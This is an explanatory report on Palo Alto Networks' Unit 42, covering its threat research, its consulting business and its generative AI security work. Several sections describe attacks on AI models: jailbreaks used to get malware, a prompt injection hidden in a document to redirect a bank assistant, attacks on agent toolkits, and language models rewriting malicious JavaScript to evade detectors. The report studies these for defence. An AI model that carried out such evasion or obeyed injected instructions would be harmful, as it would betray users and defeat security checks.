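# Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 and the origins of its generative AI security research

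## What Unit 42 is and how it earns its place in the company

Unit 42 is the threat intelligence and incident response unit of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company in Santa Clara, California. The company dates from 2005 and became known for its firewalls, which control what traffic may enter or leave a network. It now sells software for most parts of corporate security. For the fiscal year that ended in July 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported revenue of $11.48 billion and more than 70,000 customers.

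Threat intelligence is research into who carries out cyberattacks, how and why, which organisations use to improve their defences. Incident response is paid work to investigate, contain and repair a breach at a client. Unit 42 started in 2014 as a research team and added incident response through an acquisition in 2020. Since 2023 it has also published research on generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or sound on request), beginning with threats related to the chatbot ChatGPT.

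About four-fifths of the company's revenue comes from subscriptions and support. A security subscription is worth little if the product cannot recognise current attacks. That is probably the most obvious commercial reason to employ researchers, though not the only one.

### Launch and charter

Palo Alto Networks introduced Unit 42 on 22 July 2014 with the unit's first report, *419 Evolution*. A "419" scam is an email fraud, often run from Nigeria, that tries to trick individuals out of money or card details. According to Palo Alto Networks (2014), some 419 scammers had moved from targeting individuals to attacking businesses with malware. They used remote administration tools, including the commercial program NetWire, to take complete control of infected computers. Ryan Olson, the unit's intelligence director, said the scammers showed no great technical skill but were a growing threat to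 companies that had not been their main targets before.

The launch was also marketing. In the same press release, the company called traditional antivirus programs and "legacy firewalls" ineffective against these attacks and credited the discovery to its own product, WildFire. Black Hat, a large security conference, was two weeks away. *Meet the Unit 42 Team at Black Hat 2014* (Berndtson, 2014) invited readers to the company's booth for product demonstrations and to meet the unit's leads and recruiters. By 25 July, Palo Alto Networks (2014) could list more than thirty outlets that had covered the announcement, including the *New York Times* and NBC News. None of this affects whether the finding was right, but it shows that Unit 42 combined research with selling from its first day.

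The launch post, Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42* (2014), described a team under the chief security officer, Rick Howard, that used data from the company's products "to provide context into an attacker's motivations and methods". The company's leadership chose the questions it wanted answered, and these determined which data the team collected. Milrad (2022), in *Unit 42*, described the charter more fully on the company's blog. The researchers were to make sense of all the data the company was gathering about attacks on its customers, because customers needed to know who was attacking them, why and how. They were also to improve the protection in the company's own products.

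Unit 42 takes its name from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the comic science fiction novel in which 42 is the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything. Palo Alto Networks (2021) explained that the unit was meant to provide that answer for cyberthreats.

### From customers' data to a named group

Unit 42's raw material is telemetry, the data that security products send back to their maker about traffic, files and attacks at customers. One source is WildFire, which runs suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of a computer, and records what they do. In 2022 Milrad said the company's malware records were growing by over 300 million samples a day. An analyst can look at only a tiny fraction of these, and much of the skill lies in noticing which samples belong together.

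Unit 42's work on OilRig, a hacking group it named in 2016, is an example of this. In May of that year, the researchers saw emails with malicious Excel files going to financial organisations in Saudi Arabia. Palo Alto Networks' *The OilRig Campaign* (2016) describes how the spreadsheet opened on a page headed "Incompatible", with instructions to switch on macros, small programs that Excel disables by default. Anyone who did so saw plausible network data while the macro installed a backdoor, a hidden way into the computer, which the researchers called Helminth.

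Part of Helminth communicated with the attackers in an unusual way, through DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The infected computer requested the address of a made-up name, and the attackers' server replied with a series of addresses whose numbers encoded the characters of a script. An address beginning 33.33 marked the start of the script, and the computer ran the script once it received the end marker, 35.35.35.35.

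This behaviour was unusual enough for the researchers to link other samples in WildFire that shared it. Many were ordinary Windows programs instead of scripts, but their code also checked for 35.35.35.35. Two domains used by the Windows versions had also pointed to the address of the spreadsheets' control server. The researchers therefore treated the May emails as part of the same campaign as a wave of attacks from autumn 2015, which appeared to have used fake job offers as bait. Labels inside the malware matched Saudi organisations in telecommunications and defence, so the targets probably went beyond finance. The campaign's name comes from another label, a Persian word for "oily".

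The attackers' identity was harder to establish. Several of their domains had registration details that pointed to Tehran, and some used an Iranian email provider. The researchers warned that such details are "easily falsified" and said only that the operators may be based in Iran. Later, *OilRig*, from the ATT&CK Evaluations testing programme of the American non-profit MITRE, described the group as active since at least 2014 and aligned with the strategic aims of the Iranian government. This lends the attribution only limited support, because MITRE's team worked from open-source intelligence, which includes published reports like Unit 42's. There is stronger corroboration for the attacks themselves, since FireEye, a rival security company, had described the same emails in a post of 22 May 2016.

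WildFire then classed every known sample as malicious, the company's web filtering blacklisted the control domains, and AutoFocus, a research tool for customers, gained labels for the malware. The public report gave non-customers enough technical detail to search their own networks.

Tracking a group means repeating this for years. In a follow-up, Palo Alto Networks reported updated tools and new targets: a company in Qatar and government organisations in Turkey, Israel and the United States. After eight reports, the unit condensed part of what it knew into a "playbook", a structured record of the group's methods. The playbook covered three campaigns and contained 123 indicators (traces that can point to an attack, such as a domain or a file's fingerprint), which the unit matched to 19 known techniques. The unit chose open formats so that other organisations could use the data. Few tools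 could read the new format at the time, so it also released a free viewer. Milrad dates the playbook to 2016, which cannot be right because its data run to September 2017. The error is small, but the company's blog is an imprecise source for the company's history.

By November 2022 the unit had written more than 15 free articles on OilRig over six years. That month MITRE Engenuity, a MITRE foundation, published its first evaluation of managed detection and response, a service in which an outside provider watches a client's systems for attacks. Palo Alto Networks took part with a Unit 42 team, and the attacker in the exercise was modelled on OilRig. Milrad used the unit's OilRig research as a selling point for the company's paid service, writing that the company was "even more thrilled" to learn who the attacker was modelled on and then describing what buyers would receive.

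### The Crypsis purchase and the consulting business

That paid service grew out of Palo Alto Networks' purchase of The Crypsis Group, a Virginia consultancy that specialised in incident response and digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from computers. Palo Alto Networks agreed to the deal in August 2020 and closed it in September, for about $265 million in cash (Palo Alto Networks, 2020). Crypsis had more than 150 consultants, who handled some 1,300 cases a year and served over 1,700 organisations, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks To Acquire IR Firm The Crypsis Group For $265M*.

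Executives spoke openly about the sales reasons. Responders at a breached company need software on its machines to see where the attacker has been. Palo Alto Networks had such a product in Cortex XDR, which detects attacks and helps staff respond to them. Lee Klarich, the chief product officer, said that clients are typically open to installing the products from an incident response job more widely afterwards, which CRN described as "tremendous upsell and cross-sell potential". Cortex XDR had already helped customers after breaches, and Klarich said that in almost all those cases they had gone on to deploy it across the organisation. Nikesh Arora, the chief executive, told investors that the company had a record of speeding up the businesses it bought, in both products and sales.

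The company also expected the consultants' skills to improve Cortex XDR's ability to collect telemetry and manage breaches. Bret Padres, who ran Crypsis, and his team first joined the Cortex product group, not Unit 42. Their main value to the research, though, may have been that they could reconstruct attacks that got through, including at organisations that had bought their defences elsewhere. Telemetry covers only what the company's products detected at its customers.

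On 20 April 2021 the company merged the consultants with the researchers under the Unit 42 name. Wendi Whitmore led the combined group as senior vice president of cyber consulting and threat intelligence. Palo Alto Networks said at the time that the former Crypsis consultants handled more than 1,300 incidents a year and that the research team had produced more than 650 reports since 2014. CRN had reported the same incident figure when the company bought Crypsis, so it isn't evidence of growth under the new owner. The company also promised wider coverage in Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and new services to "closely complement Palo Alto Networks product offerings".

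### Size, leadership and the sale of intelligence

Milrad counted over 200 threat researchers in November 2022. More recently, the company has tended to measure Unit 42 by its cases and data. Unit 42's annual incident response report for 2026 draws on more than 750 major cases, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Palo Alto Networks' datasheet for buyers, *Unit 42 Threat Intel Services* (2026), lists 9 million new threats a day and 38 trillion telemetry signals. It gives no time period for the telemetry signals, which makes that figure hard to interpret.

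Sam Rubin, a senior vice president, heads the unit in 2026 and oversees both consulting and threat intelligence. He came from the consulting side. Palo Alto Networks' short biography, *Sam Rubin*, describes him as a former Crypsis executive who has built incident response teams and testified before Congress on ransomware and AI threats. RH-ISAC's *Meet the Speaker*, from a 2026 industry conference, gives him the same current role and lists his talk on the state of threat intelligence as sponsored by Palo Alto Networks.

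In August 2026 Palo Alto Networks launched two offerings that sell Unit 42's intelligence in its own right, described in its *Introducing Unit 42 Threat Intelligence* (2026). One builds the unit's findings into the Cortex platform and matches them to the customer's own systems. The other gives customers direct access to the analysts, with private briefings and research on request. In the datasheet, the company also promises buyers exclusive findings on new attack campaigns before they become public. Readers of the free blog may therefore get some of the research later than paying customers.

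It is unclear how much all this brings in, because the company's income statement has no separate line for Unit 42. Some of the unit's value also lies in helping to sell other products. In Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Arora told investors that Unit 42 researchers had simulated a complete AI-driven attack in under 30 minutes. He contrasted this with a standard industry response time of four days, and with the less than ten minutes that he said customers of XSIAM, a Cortex product for security teams, take to respond. The comparison is loose, because the 30 minutes come from the company's own simulation and the four days from ordinary practice, and Arora did not say whether the two response times cover the same kinds of incident. Still, it is an easy sales argument to follow, and it depends on the unit's research.

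### Terms used in the AI research

The unit's work on generative AI added a second set of terms to its reports. A language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained to predict text. Other companies build applications on top of language models. A bank, for instance, might instruct a model to discuss only the bank's accounts and put it on its website as an assistant.

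A guardrail is any safeguard against unsafe output, whether trained into the model or placed around it. If the bank's assistant refuses to write malware because its maker trained it to, that is a guardrail inside the model. A content filter is a guardrail outside the model that can block a request before the model receives it or an answer before the user sees it.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a user might get working malware by asking for it as part of a short story. Prompt injection is text that makes an application built on a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's. The user may be innocent. For example, a customer might ask a bank's assistant to summarise a document in which someone has hidden an instruction to send the customer's balance to another address.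 If the assistant follows that instruction, the injection has worked, even though the model has produced nothing its safety training forbids. The danger grows with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to take actions over many steps to reach a goal.

A red team is a group of people hired to attack an organisation's systems, with its consent, to find weaknesses. Security companies did this to networks long before chatbots existed. Red teams test language models with jailbreaks and prompt injections, and often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguard. That rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose and what they count as a success.

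## How the generative AI work began, who does it and where it appears

Unit 42's work on generative AI began with a study of criminals who used ChatGPT's name to lure victims. Peng Peng, Zhanhao Chen and Lucas Hu published the study, *ChatGPT-Themed Scam Attacks Are on the Rise*, on Unit 42's site on 20 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The ChatGPT scam study

The researchers combined three kinds of data. Domain registrations showed how many new website names referred to ChatGPT. Logs from DNS Security, a product that checks customers' requests for website addresses, showed which of those names people looked up. Advanced URL Filtering, the company's web filter, showed how many of the pages customers tried to visit were malicious.

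Unit 42 found that between November 2022 and early April 2023, monthly registrations of domains related to ChatGPT rose by 910%. Squatting domains, which imitate a brand their owner has no connection with, grew by 17,818% in the DNS logs. The web filter detected up to 118 malicious addresses a day.

The two percentages are less alarming than they sound. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so almost any later month would show a huge increase, and the researchers gave no starting numbers. The 910% also includes harmless domains, as Venkat (2023) reported when the unit repeated the figure that June. Most of the squatting domains hosted nothing malicious at the time. It is unclear what the 17,818% measures, because the text refers to domains but the matching chart shows requests for them. The 118 is more informative because it counts detected threats, but it is a daily maximum, and a small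 one for a company with tens of thousands of customers.

The timing is better evidence that people were exploiting the news. More than 300 related domains appeared shortly after Microsoft announced its new version of Bing on 7 February 2023. The web filter's figures jumped when OpenAI let other companies build ChatGPT into their software in March, and again when it released GPT-4.

The study's examples were familiar kinds of fraud. A copy of the ChatGPT website offered a Windows download that was a Trojan, malware posing as a useful program. Another site asked for card details to pay for a service that OpenAI offered free, and a third used Elon Musk's name to promote a fake cryptocurrency giveaway. The most detailed example was a browser extension called "AI ChatGPT", advertised with the video from OpenAI's extension. The researchers downloaded it and found a disguised script that stole Facebook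 account details.

The researchers used the same methods as in the unit's earlier work on groups such as OilRig, and only the lure was new. None of this work involved testing a language model. They warned that copycat chatbots might record what users typed or manipulate the answers, but they reported no test of this.

The unit seems to have published little else on generative AI that year. In June 2023, Lee Wei Yeong and four colleagues described Android malware disguised as ChatGPT apps. In April 2024, these were still the only two posts under the site's ChatGPT tag, although other relevant posts may not have been tagged.

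A follow-up in July 2024 examined how many of the new domains were harmful, which the first study had left open. According to its Japanese version, Unit 42's *生成 AI (GenAI) 人気に便乗する詐欺攻撃の傾向* (2024), people had registered about 225 domains a day with generative AI keywords since November 2022. On average, 28.75% were suspicious, 22 times the usual rate for new domains. The keywords were broad, though, so some of these domains may have had nothing to do with AI. The researchers acknowledged that "prompt", which had the highest suspicious share at 76%, isn't specific to AI.

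### "Threat Frontier" and the malware experiments

By May 2024, Rem Dudas and Bar Matalon had started testing whether an attacker could use widely available AI models to write malware. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dark Side of AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gave an early account of the work that month. The two discussed it in July on the company's podcast, in Threat Vector's *AI-Generated Cyber Threats* (2024).

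The fullest account came in October 2024, when Unit 42 published *The Unit 42 Threat Frontier: Prepare for Emerging AI Risks*, its first broad statement on generative AI. Besides the experiments, the report covered how attackers and defenders might use AI, how jailbreaks and prompt injection work, and how companies could control their own use of AI. Unit 42 announced it as the first in a series.

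Dudas and Matalon began by trial and error and got little usable code. They then turned to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and asked for code that performed one technique at a time on Windows, macOS or Linux. For example, they asked for a program that collects login details from browsers. Some of the samples worked, but each could do only one thing and broke easily. Others failed because they used commands or software libraries that don't exist. The researchers also needed jailbreaks, because the models refused once they detected a malicious purpose.

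The researchers got better results when they gave a model published articles about existing malware and asked it to write something similar. Their best example was BumbleBee, a web shell (a small program that attackers plant on a server to run commands on it). BumbleBee requires a password and has an unusual interface with yellow and black stripes. The model reproduced its functions from an article by Unit 42 and its appearance from the researchers' description.

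More complex malware was too difficult for the models. They did better with articles that explained how the code worked than with articles about what attackers had done with it. This is awkward for security companies, because the technical details they publish to help defenders were also the most useful for copying the malware.

Even a convincing copy could contain serious mistakes. On the podcast, Dudas described an attempt to imitate a well-known family of ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. The model's code didn't check the key's length. If the key was too short, the program wrote it in plain text into every encrypted file, so a victim could probably have recovered the files without paying.

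The researchers also tried simple requests that a less skilled person might make. These eventually produced working or nearly working code, but only after many attempts and repeated jailbreaks. The researchers concluded that models weren't yet good at writing malware from scratch, but could help attackers work faster and copy some existing malware.

That was plausible for the models of 2024, but it is hard to check from the report. Unit 42 didn't name the models or say how many samples it generated or what share of them worked, so nobody can repeat the experiments or compare later models against them.

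In another demonstration, two of the unit's consultants cloned the voice of Wendi Whitmore, who then led Unit 42, in about 30 minutes for one dollar. They chose the first voice-cloning service in a web search and paid for its premium version. They took Whitmore's voice from a podcast on YouTube, spent about 15 minutes cutting out everyone else, and uploaded roughly three minutes of audio. Then they wrote a message to an IT help desk in which "Whitmore" had lost her phone and needed a new password. The software produced a realistic recording from typed text, but the rhythm was more natural when a colleague read the message aloud and the software changed the voice to Whitmore's.

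The consultants judged the likeness themselves, and they didn't report playing the recording to a help desk. The software wasn't quite fast enough for a live conversation, so an attacker would have needed to prepare the lines in advance. But the consultants did show how cheap the method had become, and the unit knew of a hacking group that had already used cloned voices against help desks.

The consultants had started using generative AI in their red team work too. They used it to research the people they were trying to impersonate and to search long lists of a client's files for names that suggested passwords. One client asked for a fake message from its chief executive to use in staff training.

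### From model safeguards to AI agents

*Threat Frontier* explained eleven jailbreak techniques but didn't measure how well each worked. The unit began its own measurements the same month, when Jay Chen and Royce Lu tested a jailbreak on eight models for Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight*. On 31 December 2024 the unit published a test of another jailbreak on six models that it didn't name, according to PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails*.

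In 2025 the focus moved to AI agents. That May, Chen and Lu built the same application with two agent toolkits and tried nine attacks, including credential theft. All nine worked on both versions, according to ai-era.pages.dev's summary, *AI Agents Are Here. So Are the Threats*. The researchers therefore blamed the way developers design and configure such applications, not flaws in either toolkit. The same month, the unit presented a framework in which agents carry out the attack themselves, from reconnaissance to data theft, according to AppSec Adventures' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025).

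In *Trust No Skill*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) studied agents on a much larger scale. They examined 49,943 "skills", add-ons that give agents new abilities, from the public registry of the agent software OpenClaw. They compared each skill's description with what its code and instructions would make an agent do, and found a mismatch in 80%. Most mismatches came from careless documentation, but 5% of the skills contained a chain of steps that could amount to an attack, such as reading a password and then sending it elsewhere. An automated system made these judgements, and the researchers described the flagged skills as candidates for review, not confirmed attacks.

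The unit also began to report on real attackers who used AI agents. On 30 July 2026 it published its findings on an autonomous hacking campaign, according to Drakon Systems' *When the Attacker Runs an Agent* (2026). In September it described an intrusion in which agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in under ten hours (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, 2026).

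The kind of evidence had changed as the subject changed. The scam study relied on customers' telemetry, while the researchers created the attacks themselves when they tested models and agents. The 2026 cases came from real attacks, as did much of the unit's older work.

### The researchers and their teams

Unit 42 said it had consulted experts across Palo Alto Networks for *Threat Frontier*, and it credited 17 authors. Their job titles cover threat intelligence, security research, consulting, software engineering and data science. They also include a technical editor, the technology chief of the company's connected-device security business, and David Moulton, the director of content marketing. The report doesn't list what each person contributed, but Moulton's credit means marketing had some part in producing the report as well as promoting it.

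Some authors clearly belonged to Unit 42. Michael Spisak leads its cybersecurity research and development and builds prototypes for its consultants and clients, according to Unit 42's *Michael Spisak*. The consultants who cloned Whitmore's voice also worked for the unit. Kyle Wilhoit probably did too, since he was director of threat research. By the summer of 2026, Andy Piazza was Unit 42's senior director of threat research, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*.

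Several of the main AI researchers worked elsewhere in the company. Dudas and Matalon belonged to the research group for the Cortex platform. Matalon said on the podcast that their team collects malware samples and other companies' reports, tests the samples against Cortex XDR and passes any gaps to colleagues to fix. With the malware experiments, the two hoped to generate samples in bulk to test the product. Unit 42's site lists Lucas Hu, who worked on both the scam study and *Threat Frontier*, as a data scientist in the company's enterprise research and development.

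Jay Chen's position is less clear, because in August 2024 he gave his affiliation as both Unit 42 and Prisma Cloud, the company's cloud security product, in Security BSides Las Vegas' *Jay Chen* (2024). He specialised in cloud security before shifting his focus to generative AI, according to pretalx's *Jay Chen*. His co-author Royce Lu started in malware research and moved to network security before taking up language models, and pretalx's *Royce Lu* lists his employer only as Palo Alto Networks. Lu also co-wrote the 2023 post on Android malware.

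Hongliang Liu, who co-wrote the study of agent skills, joined the company in 2024 and works in its AI Research team, according to Unit 42. Yu Fu and Haozhe Zhang, who co-wrote *Threat Frontier*, are senior researchers, but their titles don't name a team. The patent listings on TREA add only that Fu appears on a company application from 2025.

Unit 42 publishes the articles that carry its name, but another team may have done the research. Some of the AI work came from teams whose main job was to improve a product.

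### Where the work appears and who checks it

Most of the research appears on Unit 42's own site, where the company decides what to publish. Colleagues provide some checking; Peng, Chen and Hu thanked six for their advice on the scam study. That study also listed the domains and the digital fingerprints of the malicious files so other researchers could investigate them. Chen and Lu released the code of the application they attacked in 2025, but the malware experiments came with nothing comparable.

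The company's podcast and webinars mainly publicise the work. Moulton, who interviewed Dudas and Matalon, later became their co-author. *Navigate the threat of AI-powered cyberattacks*, a webinar by Graven, Hu and colleagues on the company's channel, had six speakers, five of whom had co-written the report they were presenting. Podcasts and webinars can still add useful detail, such as the ransomware mistake, which isn't in the written report. The podcast transcript needs some care. It has Dudas saying that a 15-year-old without any knowledge "can" stumble upon generating malware, but the written report has "can't", which fits the rest of his answer better.

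Testimony to Congress carries more authority, but it isn't necessarily checked more carefully. Daniel Sergile, a senior consulting director at Unit 42, submitted *Held for Ransom* (2024) to a House subcommittee on 16 April 2024. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, and members can question a witness, but nobody reviews the evidence beforehand as a scientific journal would. Sergile supported his points on ransomware with figures, saying, for example, that attackers harassed specific individuals in 27% of the unit's ransomware cases, up from 1% a few years earlier. He also said that AI was helping criminals write phishing messages, get past banks' identity checks and move through networks faster, but he gave no figures or cases to support this.

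Six months later, the unit was more cautious in *Threat Frontier*, acknowledging that it was hard to know how much attackers were using AI. Sergile's statements were public by then, and PYMNTS quoted one in its article on the December jailbreak test.

Conference talks vary in who selects them. At Black Hat in August 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) scheduled its own sessions, including a Unit 42 briefing on the risks of the most advanced models. Independent organisers usually choose talks from competing proposals, which filters out weak ideas, but they rarely check the data. Chen spoke at Security BSides Las Vegas in August 2024 about using language models to find software flaws. In July 2025, he and Lu had a 20-minute conference slot on how to take over agents built with Amazon's Bedrock service.

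A few of the researchers also write academic papers. Wu and colleagues posted their full method on arXiv, where scientists share papers that may not have been peer reviewed. They stated the limits of their work, including that an attacker who had read the paper could design a skill to fool the system.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025), a paper on how firmly models refuse harmful requests, first appeared on arXiv. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted it for its main programme in 2026. Outside specialists review NeurIPS papers, which is more scrutiny than any of the unit's other publication venues provides. Reviewers don't normally rerun the experiments, but Li and Liu released their code so that others can. Tung-Ling Li disclosed that he had started the work at Palo Alto Networks, and he now also lists another company, Crusoe AI. Neither author listed Unit 42 as an affiliation.

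## Protection or marketing: the research and the products it supports

Palo Alto Networks argues that its AI research protects customers sooner, because the researchers find out what attackers could do with AI and the company improves its products before many criminals have tried it. Sceptics see the research as marketing, because it makes a threat look urgent and the company sells the remedy. The same article can both help protect customers and promote the company's products.

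### The JavaScript study

The company's best example is a study of malicious JavaScript. JavaScript is the programming language that runs inside web pages, and criminals use it in fake login pages that steal passwords. Unit 42 published the study in December 2024, according to The Hacker News' *AI to Generate 10,000+ Malware Variants* (2024). It started from the premise that language models were poor at writing new malware but good at rewriting old malware so that scanners miss it.

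Unit 42's *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t* explains the method. The researchers started with a real malicious script and a list of rewriting instructions, such as renaming the variables, splitting up pieces of text or adding code that does nothing. A language model applied each instruction separately. The researchers used an analysis tool to check what each new version did and discarded any that behaved differently from the original. They scored the rest with the company's own detector and used the version it rated least malicious as the starting point for the next round. They repeated this until the list ran out.

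One password-stealing script began with a score of almost 1, meaning the detector was nearly certain it was malicious. Removing unneeded spaces made little difference. Splitting up the text lowered the score to about 0.91, and renaming the variables then lowered it to less than 0.01. Thirteen companies' scanners had flagged the original on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many scanners at once. None flagged the final version, even four days later. Across a few hundred scripts, the process changed the detector's verdict from malicious to benign 88% of the time.

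The researchers could see the detector's score after every change, an advantage that criminals usually lack. The VirusTotal result suggests that a script rewritten to fool one detector can fool others too, but Unit 42 gave exact numbers for only one script.

The researchers then used the same method for defence. They made 10,000 rewrites of phishing scripts from 2021 and earlier, added them to the detector's training data and retrained it. The new version detected 10% more of the real malicious scripts from 2022 and later. This was a sensible test because it used later, real attacks instead of more of the researchers' own rewrites. The company put the retrained detector into Advanced URL Filtering, its web filter. In November 2024 the detector caught several phishing scripts that were not yet on VirusTotal. One resembled a script from May 2022, with added code to send stolen passwords through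 the messaging app Telegram.

There is good reason to think customers benefited, but it is hard to tell how much, because Unit 42 didn't publish the detection rate before or after the change. If the old rate was 80%, for example, a 10% increase could mean 88% or 90%. Unit 42 also didn't say whether the new detector blocked more harmless pages. The original training data in the experiment was a few years old, and a product that regularly learns from recent attacks might gain less. The article also gives two figures for how much the detector catches each week, "thousands" of web pages in the summary and "tens of thousands" of attacks in the conclusion.

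The study is weaker evidence of a new threat. Some of the scripts in the 2022 data probably predate ChatGPT, and Unit 42 didn't claim that criminals had used AI to write the scripts it caught in November. It attributed the improvement to the detector becoming less sensitive to superficial changes, whoever makes them.

Unit 42 also argued that AI rewrites are harder to detect than the output of obfuscator.io, a popular tool for disguising JavaScript, because they look more like ordinary code. It supported this by measuring how random the text was, but did not compare how often scanners caught each kind. Two months earlier, in *Threat Frontier*, Unit 42 had reported that the AI versions were "just as good" as such tools at getting past scanners. This smaller claim suggests that criminals may already have had much of the same advantage from a free tool.

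Unit 42 shared the findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange intelligence to protect their customers. Sharing them fits the company's account better than the sceptical one, since competitors' customers could benefit too.

### The AI security products

The detector improved an existing product, but Palo Alto Networks has also built a line of products specifically for AI, starting with controls for ChatGPT. In April 2023 it added three labels to its firewalls for recognising traffic to OpenAI, so that customers could, for instance, block the chatbot but allow OpenAI's other pages. On 3 May, Palo Alto Networks (2023) announced further controls in its cloud access security broker, a product that monitors and restricts employees' use of online services. Customers could limit ChatGPT to certain users and stop confidential data from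 being sent to it.

The company announced three dedicated products on 7 May 2024. As Palo Alto Networks (2024) described them, each deals with a different part of a company's use of AI:

- AI Access Security controls which AI tools employees use and what data they put into them.
- AI Security Posture Management looks for weaknesses and bad settings in the models and applications that a company runs.
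- AI Runtime Security protects AI applications while people are using them, including against prompt injection.

All three were still in beta testing, with general release expected in July, according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO Nikesh Arora*. AI Access Security became generally available in August.

On 28 April 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) introduced Prisma AIRS, a broader platform built on the 2024 products. It scans AI models for tampering, checks settings, protects running applications and guards AI agents against the misuse of their tools. It also tests a customer's AI systems with automated red teaming.

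The same day, the company agreed to buy Protect AI, a specialist in AI security. It completed the purchase on 22 July and said that Protect AI's technology and staff would be a "cornerstone" of Prisma AIRS, the platform it had already announced. Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, became a vice president for Prisma AIRS. Palo Alto Networks completed the integration with version 2.0 of the platform, released on 28 October 2025.

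In Palo Alto Networks' announcements of April, July and October 2025, Unit 42 appears only in the standard company description at the end. The company publicly credited Protect AI. This complicates the idea that Unit 42's research produces the company's AI products, though its researchers may have contributed without being mentioned.

Unit 42 also sells consulting on AI. In its AI Security Assessment, it advises on how employees can use generative AI safely and how developers can secure applications built with it. The launch date is unclear, but Unit 42 was promoting the service by October 2024.

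A larger service, Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense, followed on 17 April 2026. Palo Alto Networks' *Introducing Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense* (2026) describes three stages. Consultants first use advanced AI models to look for weaknesses in a client's systems and test which ones an attacker could combine. They then plan improvements to the client's defences, and finally help carry them out.

Clients also receive six months' free use of three products, including Cortex XDR. Existing customers of those products don't qualify, so the offer is clearly meant to win new ones. Klarich had expected the Crypsis purchase to bring in new customers too.

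By August 2026 the consultants were also using OpenAI's specialised security models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks to run OpenAI cyber models inside customer networks* (2026). Unit 42 said that 36% of the weaknesses it had found matched no entry in the standard public catalogue of software flaws. These may not all be newly discovered flaws, because the service also looks for leaked passwords and bad settings, which wouldn't normally have an entry. Rubin said the company had briefed more than 1,000 security teams since the launch and introduced hundreds of customers to the service.

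### The sceptical case

The cybersecurity writer Tom Kranz made the general argument against research of this kind when he criticized another security company, Trend Micro, for its warnings about "rogue AI". His *What Trend Micro gets wrong about Rogue AI* argues that a company selling AI-based tools has a commercial interest in exaggerating what AI can do, and that if nobody challenges the exaggeration, executives buy products out of fear instead of working out which risks matter to them.

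A second criticism, about the numbers, comes from flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, which is about CrowdStrike, a competitor of Palo Alto Networks. The blogger objected to accepting CrowdStrike's figures for how fast attackers move while rejecting its figure for how many use AI, because both came from the same telemetry and had the same selection bias. Unit 42's telemetry has a similar limitation, since it covers Palo Alto Networks' own customers.

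In *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, the research firm Forrester criticized some security professionals for dismissing useful intelligence as "marketing noise". It was defending AI developers that had published how attackers abused the developers' own products. This offers little support to Unit 42, because Forrester called security vendors "anything but transparent".

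None of these writers was discussing Unit 42, and whether their criticism applies to it depends on what the unit has published. *Threat Frontier* is the most useful publication to check because it advises buyers directly. It lists "three critical capabilities" that an organisation needs to adopt AI safely. These closely match the features of AI Access Security that Palo Alto Networks had described two months earlier in *Secure AI Access by Design* (2024). Even the 2023 ChatGPT controls, which the company sold as a firewall add-on, provided much of what the list describes.

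| Advice in *Threat Frontier* (October 2024) | ChatGPT controls (May 2023) | AI Access Security (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify who is using AI applications, when and where | Show ChatGPT traffic on the customer's network | Shows which AI applications are in use and by whom, with a catalogue of over 600 |
| Detect when people use sensitive data | Detect and block sensitive data on its way to ChatGPT | Scans for sensitive data in over 300 categories |
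| Control access in detail | Allow or block ChatGPT by user, group or function | Sets rules by role, department or type of upload |

The advice is reasonable. A company can't protect its data if it doesn't know where employees are sending it, and Unit 42 said that most organisations it had worked with were using AI tools, with or without controls. It said readers could track this use themselves or hire a partner. But the advice doesn't follow from the report's experiments, which were about writing malware and cloning a voice. Neither showed an employee leaking data to a chatbot. Palo Alto Networks was already selling all three capabilities when it called them critical, and its director of content marketing co-wrote the report.

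Other parts of *Threat Frontier* are harder to explain as sales material. Unit 42's summary of the report began with the "good news" that conventional security still worked against attackers who used AI, and described the changes so far as "evolutionary, not revolutionary". Neither statement seems likely to frighten people into buying new products, although Palo Alto Networks also sells a lot of conventional security.

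The company's tone was different when it launched Frontier AI Defense in 2026, warning that organisations that waited would have to respond "on the worst possible day". On the sales page, Palo Alto Networks' *Frontier AI Defense*, Klarich says that the company has tested the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found them "extraordinarily capable" at finding and exploiting flaws. The company then invites readers to hire Unit 42. It was using its own test results as an advertisement, but the claim has outside support, since Anthropic held back one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of such abilities.

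### Product notices in the articles

Unit 42's articles usually tell readers which of the company's products will protect them. In the 2023 scam study, Unit 42 did so in both the summary and the conclusion. It named three subscriptions and said they covered all the malicious sites and files in the article. This claim is useful to existing customers, who will want to know whether they are safe, and specific enough for them to check.

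The notice in the summary of *Threat Frontier* is vaguer, saying that customers are "better protected" from the threats in the report. It names all three of the 2024 AI products and two older ones, and promotes the AI Security Assessment as "aimed squarely" at the issues discussed. One of those issues was a caller using a cloned voice to ask a help desk for a new password, and the company's descriptions of the five products don't suggest that they would stop such a call. Unit 42 revised the notice on 16 October 2024 to update the information about protections.

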